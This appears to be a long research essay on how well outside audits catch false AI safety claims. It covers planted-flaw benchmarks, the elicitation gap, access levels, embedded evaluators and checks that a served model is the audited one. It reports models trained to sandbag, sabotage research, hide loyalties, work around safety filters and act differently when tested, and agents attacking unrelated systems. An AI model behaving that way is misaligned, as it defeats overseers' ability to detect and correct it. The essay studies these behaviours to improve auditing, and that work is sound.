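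These averages cover very different results. With chat alone, the auditor noticed in 60 of 64 runs that a model was withholding information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 that a model was agreeing with users who were wrong. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Extra tools did not always help. One that was meant to make the target more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. A single figure for detection power would therefore be misleading for this auditor, let alone for AI audits in general.

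### Audits that can raise false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark measures how well an auditor can identify a flaw when there is one. A real auditor also has to decide whether there is a flaw at all, and may conclude that a developer's true claim is false.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models for this reason. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they scored lower on some tests than they were capable of. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In a further phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they found the sandbagger they had missed. Their final score was two out of five, the same as if they had flagged every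 model. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single team of auditors.

Anthropic's staff did better with less well-hidden flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. He identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was easy to miss among so many transcripts, and the researcher found it by reading the most suspicious ones.

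Catching three out of three models is encouraging but weak evidence. An audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. The result also provides no evidence about models that conceal what they are doing, which Treutlein and colleagues name as the main limitation.

Auditors of a safety claim may also have to check the developer's research. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions whose main conclusions were wrong. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience did 104 audits of these 22 projects. For each audit they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work, AI assistance and permission to rerun anything. They knew each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

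The auditors did barely better than chance. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was the more suspicious 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Shenoy and colleagues counted a project as flagged if its auditor thought sabotage at least 54% likely. By that measure, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. On average, an auditor fully identified only 17% of the flaws in a sabotaged project. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32% without running any experiments, but there were so few projects that the difference could be due to chance. One person, who already knew the honest results, did all the sabotage, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

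### Planted and natural flaws

Nobody knows how well these rates carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Planted flaws may be easier to find because they tend to be narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the training used to plant a flaw changes a small, readable part of a model's internal workings, whereas a natural flaw might be spread more widely. The auditors also know they are taking part in an exercise, and someone told to expect sabotage half the time will probably search harder than someone doing a routine check on a reputable company.

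On the other hand, natural flaws may not be hidden. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, and they acknowledge that this may make the models harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. A model that works out a plan to underperform may reveal it in its written reasoning, but their models didn't need to reason about doing so. Detection also depends on how much the auditors already know. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who saw only inputs and outputs never detected a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured.

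Some planted behaviours are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models, apparently the smaller versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven passed. An auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of the other six may have missed very little.

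Finding flaws that nobody planted doesn't show what share of them an audit catches, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic's conversational agent noticed that Claude Opus 4 very often began to express spiritual bliss after talking to a copy of itself for long enough. This shows that the agent can find behaviour that nobody planted, but not how much it overlooked. A developer could get a better estimate by keeping old versions of models whose flaws were discovered only after release, and giving them to auditors who haven't heard about those flaws.

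Until someone does this, I would treat low detection rates for planted flaws as more informative than high ones. Auditors who miss planted flaws that nobody tried to hide will probably miss similar natural ones, but those who catch most planted flaws may still miss flaws that are subtler or more diffuse.

### The elicitation gap

An audit may also underestimate what a model can do, because other people may later get better performance from it than the testers did. This difference is called the elicitation gap.

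Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete half of a set of tasks, and testers get it to complete 30%. The claim that the model is safe is then true only if no other way of using the model would raise that figure by 20 percentage points or more. If users later find a way to add 25 points, the claim was false all along. The audit missed this because of how the testers used the model, so repeating the same test would not have helped.

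The gap between how a model performs in testing and what it can do can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks, changing how testers elicited a model's abilities affected the results much more than switching to a different version of the model. Taylor and colleagues could measure the gap directly because they knew what their sandbagging models were capable of. Better prompting didn't reliably restore the models' full performance, but training on a single correct answer to a question from the test did so for every model. Training on examples from other tests didn't work. The tests had clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging that arises naturally might be harder to remove.

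The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous, since she can use the higher score whatever caused it.

The tools also improve after an audit is over. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an addition to a model's weights that makes it describe behaviours it has learned. They tried it on the two sandbagging models from the UK institute's exercise, where ten earlier methods had failed to identify sandbagging reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other flaws. The answers did not correctly describe what the two models were doing, but they gave auditors a reason to look closer.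 On AuditBench, the adapter led to success in 59% of runs. The next-best tool in that comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own best tool.

Developers acknowledge the problem but rarely quantify it. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 had weak deception abilities on complex tasks, but added, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for how well its framework explains its allowance for later improvements. The framework seems to include a safety margin for these improvements, but does not explain which ones the developer considered or how it forecast them.

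Tests can also exaggerate a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether evaluations of chemical and biological risk underestimate or overestimate it. One reason is that they usually test a single AI tool, while a real project might involve several tools and much work away from a computer.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Auditors want a model to treat them as it treats everyone else, but it may respond to who it thinks it is working for, as well as to signs that it is being tested.

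*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026) gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the user's name, email address and job. The 280 identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. Each model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

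When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten and reasoned more often before answering. Invented colleagues of these people had a smaller effect in the same direction. A few individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of a borderline request. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 percentage points more likely to be suspicious. An auditor therefore can't assume that being recognised by a model always makes the model look safer or always makes it look worse.

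Zhong and colleagues then compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, so reading their reasoning would not reveal the effect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

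For now the effects are mostly too small to overturn an audit's findings, and they appeared mainly in tasks that call for judgement. In a pilot, the researchers found no effect when they asked a model whether a transcript showed another model cheating on its task. But many evaluations use made-up names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that a model shows only towards real ones. An auditor could at least run part of her test under her own name and part under an ordinary customer's, and report the difference.

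### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety claim is false, and an auditor then reports that she found nothing wrong. Assume for now that her audit never flags a true claim. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 200 would be false and 800 true. If the audit catches 50% of false claims, it flags 100 of them and passes the other 100, along with all 800 true ones. So 100 of the 900 claims that pass are false, and the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 11%.

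With a detection power of 10%, 180 of the 980 claims that pass are false, so the share of false claims falls only from 20% to about 18%. With a detection power of 90%, it falls to 2.4%. The auditor's report could be identical in both cases, so without an estimate of detection power, readers can't tell whether a clean report should change their minds a lot or hardly at all.

False alarms weaken a clean report further. If the audit flags a share d of false claims and a share f of true ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the claim is false by

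(1 − d) / (1 − f)

The last two rows of this table use the rates that Shenoy, Zang and colleagues measured, with a strict and a loose threshold for suspicion:

| False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance the claim is false after a clean result | Chance the claim is false after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 51% | 31% | 15% | 29% |
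| 82% | 73% | 14% | 22% |

An auditor could catch 82% of false claims mainly by flagging nearly everything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the rate of false flags alongside the rate of detection wherever an auditor's performance has been measured.

The 20% starting probability is a judgement. A reader who started with a 50% probability that the claim was false would lower it to 33% after a clean result from the audit with 50% power and no false alarms. Auditors can't settle what each reader should believe before the audit, but they can estimate how much their result should change that belief.

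Additional audits help less when auditors miss the same flaws. Two independent audits with 50% power would together catch 75% of false claims, so a claim with a 20% chance of being false would have about a 6% chance after passing both. If both auditors miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 11%, the same as after one audit. In the experiment with sabotaged research, a typical audit missed about 74% of the flaws entirely, and each flaw was present in three to six audits. If the misses had been independent, about 8 of the 33 flaws would have been missed in every audit that contained them. The actual number was 16.

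Detection power also depends on when the auditor looks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. An audit that tests only the finished model has zero detection power for that kind of problem, however skilled the auditor.

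Showing that an audit has high detection power requires many planted flaws. To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of a certain kind of flaw, an auditor would have to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if she missed one. The flaws would have to be distinct, because finding the same one in several models is not independent evidence. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, which is too few to meet this standard.

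## What auditors need to see

An auditor's chance of catching a false claim depends partly on what the developer lets her see. With black-box access, she sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the steps in between, and white-box access covers all the internals, including the weights and the training process.

### Replaying a program on different data

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, by Tudor Cebere and colleagues, divides the code in a private program into two kinds. A few functions take in private data and add noise. The rest of the code, which does things like choosing settings or deciding which step comes next, should work the same way regardless of whose data is included. The noise-adding functions are well understood, and most bugs come from how the rest of the program uses them.

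One auditing tool runs a program on one dataset and records the input, output and random number generator state for every call to a noise-adding function. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each noise-adding function return its recorded output and resets the random number generator to the recorded state. The noisy results and all other random choices are therefore the same in both runs. If the program still takes a different branch, or a supposedly fixed setting changes, private data must have leaked into code that should not depend on it.

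The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding function in the two runs. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the input. If the two inputs differ by more than the sensitivity stated in the code, the function adds too little noise.

One of the bugs was in SmartNoise, an open-source library. The faulty function estimates covariances, which measure how pairs of columns vary together, and other algorithms in the library rely on it. It limits every value to a permitted range and saves the result as a new dataset, but then calculates the covariances from the original dataset. If the permitted range is 0 to 10, one person's limited values in two columns have a product of at most 100. Someone with 1,000 in both columns has a product of a million in the original data, and noise meant to hide contributions of around 100 will not hide that.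 The tool found the problem by comparing two numbers from two runs, and identified the call where it happened.

A black-box auditor could easily miss this bug. If every value is within the permitted range, the cut changes nothing and the broken program behaves like a correct one. The auditor has to think to plant an extreme value. The grey-box tool needs one too, and Cebere and colleagues included large outliers in their test data. With such an outlier, a black-box auditor could probably find the bug if she tested the covariance function alone. But if she sees only the final output of a long program that uses the function, later steps may obscure the effect, and she may need a huge number of runs and a carefully designed attack to detect it. Even if she succeeds, she will know only that the program leaks too much, not whether the fault lies in the cut, the noise or a later step.

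Some of the other bugs would be hard to catch from outside for different reasons. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data program can apply two noisy procedures to the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, but counts only one. The real privacy loss is then 2ε, and the looser black-box audits often miss an error of that size. In Synthcity, the noise formula gives zero if one setting equals the number of columns, so the program publishes the true values. An auditor who tried only other settings would miss the bug.

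Cebere and colleagues report 13 violations in 12 libraries, although their table of results marks only 12. Eight of the libraries had at least one bug. One bug, in SmartNoise SQL, made the program overstate its privacy loss, so it did not expose anyone's data. The researchers stopped testing each algorithm at the first bug, so there may be more.

The grey-box tool is meant for finding honest mistakes. Developers have to mark which functions add noise and which values should stay the same, so a dishonest developer could leave the incriminating parts unmarked. A clean result covers only the datasets and branches tested, and a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs will probably not show up. Gilbert and McMillan had already shown in theory that information from the owner can make testing much easier, and the tool puts this into practice.

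### What each kind of access adds

When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) appeared, outside audits of leading AI models relied mainly on queries. In this early paper, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need access to the model's internals, which lets them mount stronger attacks and train the model further, and "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because nobody can interpret the results otherwise.

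Later experiments with planted flaws support them, since training data, interpretability tools and further training all helped auditors find flaws. But different kinds of access help with different claims:

| What the auditor sees | What she can check | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to her queries | Whether the model fails on the prompts she tries | Failures on other prompts |
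| Weights | What further training brings out, how likely rare answers are, and whether the model's internal activity suggests that it recognises a test | Problems in how the company uses the model |
| Training data and earlier versions | Whether test questions were in the training data, and when a problem first appeared | How the data will affect behaviour in new situations |
| Logs | How often a known failure happens, and whether safeguards ran | Anything nobody logged |
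| Internal tests | Whether the company published a fair selection of its results | Failures the tests could not detect |
| Compute records | Whether there were large training runs that the company did not mention | What a model learned or did |
| Staff interviews | How the company made a decision, who objected, and which records to ask for | Anything staff do not know or will not say |

An auditor with good black-box access can test whether Fable's safeguards stop a particular request. She can do very little to check OpenAI's claim that it monitors all of Astra's tool use, and even access to the weights would not help. She would need the monitoring log and a separate count of the requests, perhaps from billing or compute records. If that count is higher than the number of requests in the log, some requests went unmonitored.

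Logs would also help an auditor check Anthropic's figure for how often its model works around safety filters or permission checks, which counts only the incidents that Anthropic's monitors caught. The auditor could randomly sample 30,000 completions that the monitors did not flag. If she checked them all and found no incidents, she could use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than one incident per 10,000 unflagged completions. This assumes that she would recognise any incident she read, and she might need an AI system to help her read that many completions.

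Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm. Auditors can learn about internal use and procedures from company records and staff, but not from the model alone.

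Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that "These auditors need access to people, primarily," and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. That is an exaggeration, but auditors can fail even with complete documents. In the experiment with sabotaged safety research, the auditors had the full record of each project but could not question the person who had done the work, and they caught only about half of the sabotaged projects. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands.

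Auditors faced with a million documents can also start from a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. An auditor who knows which claim she is testing can request the records that would contradict it if it were false.

### Four levels of assurance

Since auditors will have different amounts of access, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to report one of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which reflect how much the auditors had to take on trust.

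At AAL-1, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company, so they may never learn of an unflattering test that the company leaves out. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company as well as in one product. They still have to take some of the company's claims on trust.

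At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume progressively less and examine the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4 they should be able to "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception". When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, they considered neither level technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot projects to make them so.

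The levels grade the audit, not the company, so auditors could conclude from an AAL-4 audit that a company is dangerous. The level alone also doesn't determine how likely an audit is to catch a flaw, because that also depends on the auditors' skill and the kind of flaw. An AAL-2 auditor who reads the wrong files might be less likely to catch a particular false claim than a customer who tries the right prompt. A report would be more useful if it gave both the level and any evidence of how often the same methods catch planted flaws.

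### Can auditors rule out deception?

Testing a model cannot establish that a company is not deceiving its auditors, which is the assurance AAL-4 is meant to provide. That assurance has to cover every form of deception, and a company that wants to hide something can do so where auditors are unlikely to test.

Auditors can also look for deception by checking whether different records agree. This gives them a better chance of finding it, especially when the deception is large, because more records could contradict it. A company that hid a large training run would have to account for thousands of chips, their electricity and the time of the people who ran them. It would need to falsify many records, including some held by suppliers, and everyone involved would have to tell the same story.

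The words "materially significant" also make the promise more realistic by limiting it to deception that matters, but an important lie can leave few traces. One employee might delete an alarming test result in a few minutes, and if nobody else had seen it, the auditor might have no other record to compare. The promise is therefore more realistic for secret training runs than for suppressed results.

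Even if auditors could rule out deception, the company's claims might still be false, because its staff may mistakenly believe that a model is safe. They may have run poor tests, or the model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

It would be more accurate to say that an AAL-4 audit makes significant deception very unlikely. Auditors could try to measure how unlikely with a test like those that use models with planted flaws. A cooperative company could falsify some of its records without telling the auditors which, then see how many the auditors noticed. The company would have to keep the true records safe and correct the false ones afterwards. Its staff also might not lie as carefully in an exercise as they would to protect a product.

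### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all the information relevant to the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's computing power and training.

These concerns apply to auditors as well as the public. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and an auditor who holds a copy gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regards both attacks as near misses and has since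 spent more on security. An auditor who works for rival companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain what customers typed. Someone who asked a chatbot about an illness did not expect an auditor to read the conversation. Removing names helps, but other details in the conversation can still identify the person.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to break into their systems. They suggest similar arrangements for AI. For example, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could read material too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary or analysis. This would protect the secrets,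 but the auditors would have to trust the AI system, which is awkward if it comes from the company they are auditing. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a particular program ran, without revealing the data, but they cannot confirm that the program is safe.

Few of these concerns justify limiting auditors to querying the model. An auditor can examine the weights on the company's own computers without taking a copy, and she can interview staff without seeing any customer's conversations. Deciding what she may publish is harder.

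### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most prominent proposal for deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He was responding partly to the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

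The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

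The terms he set out in September, as Krywko reports them, would give evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the arrangement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data,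 legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

METR had much less freedom under an earlier agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that same month, relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use that right or redact anything. But readers cannot know about a review that a company has vetoed, so published reviews could give too favourable a picture.

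Other companies may not have gone as far. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

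### The dispute over redaction

Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had ruled out redacting findings for being unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's position seems too strong. An auditor who finds a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model should not publish the method while it still works, and no auditor should publish customers' conversations. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because a company can have a real commercial reason to hide the evidence readers most need.

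METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The best evidence on that is also of great interest to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR describes the company's right to redact for this assessment as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the news report.

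METR could still publish its main conclusions. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable protection because readers can at least see that something is missing. But METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly, so they have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

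Cotra sees this as a reason to make the evidence public wherever possible, because she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Where publication would be dangerous, another outsider could read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator would be better placed than a board to decide whether a redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation.

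### The risk of capture

Putting evaluators in the office gives them the access to people that Chiodo wants, but he worries that it might weaken their independence. He imagines that auditors who have a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday staff drinks would find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

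Auditors who work outside the company can feel this pressure too. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing all this. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return might give that company the benefit of the doubt too often.

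In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit such pressures. The signatories ask that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their terms of access. They also ask that AI companies not own or govern evaluators, make payments that depend on their findings, or have other significant business with them. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction.

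The condition about other business may be hard to meet. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A firm of that size can probably hire the range of experts that Chiodo says an audit needs. It may also have more to lose than a small non-profit if it upsets a company whose products its clients use.

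The open letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's employees. An evaluator who had become too friendly with the company would then have to explain why others with the same access reached a harsher conclusion. But the evaluators might still all go easy on the company, because they all depend on it.

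## Whether the audited system is the one in use

Even an evaluator who works inside the company examines one version of a system at one time. The public relies on whatever the company is running today, which may differ from the audited version. The company may since have trained the model further, edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation), loosened a filter or connected a new tool. Staff may also use a version with fewer restrictions than customers get. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a model, for example, but testing Mythos does not test Fable's safeguards.

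Some of these differences are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An auditor who examined only the weights would not have found either problem.

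A company that resells access to AI models may also serve a different model from the one it names, so a safety test run through a reseller may measure the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for Google's own service. On safety tests, some resold models looked less harmful than the official ones and others looked nearly twice as harmful.

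### Comparing two services

To check a model's identity from outside, an auditor can send the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model that she trusts. She can't compare single answers, because a model's answers vary by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare batches instead. They measure the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The distance between batches A and B is then

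(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both batches of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the batches and recalculates it many times.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection power of 77% at a false alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. It had to detect watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save money. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. One of Perplexity's models differed from Meta's published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

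The test is much weaker if a provider swaps models only some of the time. The distance is a squared quantity, so if a fifth of the answers come from a substitute, the distance is only a twenty-fifth of what it would be for a complete swap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantized model into those from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged a swap about as often as it would for an honest provider. With smaller models, it usually missed even a complete switch to the quantized version. A provider could also recognise an auditor's standard prompts and send only those to the real model.

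Honest providers also complicate audits, because they run the same model in different ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identifies models by asking them for random numbers, which each model produces with its own biases. The paper compares pairs of providers offering the same model, finds differences in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributes them to quantization and low-level software. A customer may want to know about such differences, but they don't show that a provider substituted another model.

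*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for legitimate differences. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and measures how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. She then adjusts for the provider's settings, which shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that are still far too improbable. When the researchers set Gao and colleagues' test to allow the same legitimate differences, it had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. In 13 of 16 settings, the new test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, for under 16 cents in fees, and it wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 7% of the time. But when one provider's substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

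This test requires the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. An auditor of those models could save a batch of answers during her audit and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with later ones. She should include requests that the safeguards ought to block, because if the company later removed a filter on weapons questions, the model's answers to ordinary prompts would look the same.

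### Watching for changes

Repeating such a comparison every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to monitor services that report the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and watched for lasting shifts in the reported probabilities. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. Almost all involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

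In a 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, report token probabilities. Their method instead uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

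An auditor cannot tell from either method whether a change matters for safety, because new weights and a routine software update can look alike. Finding no change is also weak evidence that the system is the same, because a model since trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase might still answer the prompt "x" as it did before.

### Proving which model ran

An auditor with inside access can identify a model exactly by calculating a hash of its weights, a short string that in practice no other file will produce. She can publish the hash of the weights she tested, but customers still need evidence that their answers came from weights with the same hash. A provider can offer a cryptographic proof of this.

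*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that produces such proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. The proof then shows that the committed model, given a particular prompt and random seed, produces exactly the answer the customer received. For 4,096 tokens, one graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds to make the proof, which is 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute the tokens. Each such proof costs 6.4 cents to make and is about 141 megabytes. An ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds without the weights.

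Progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token.

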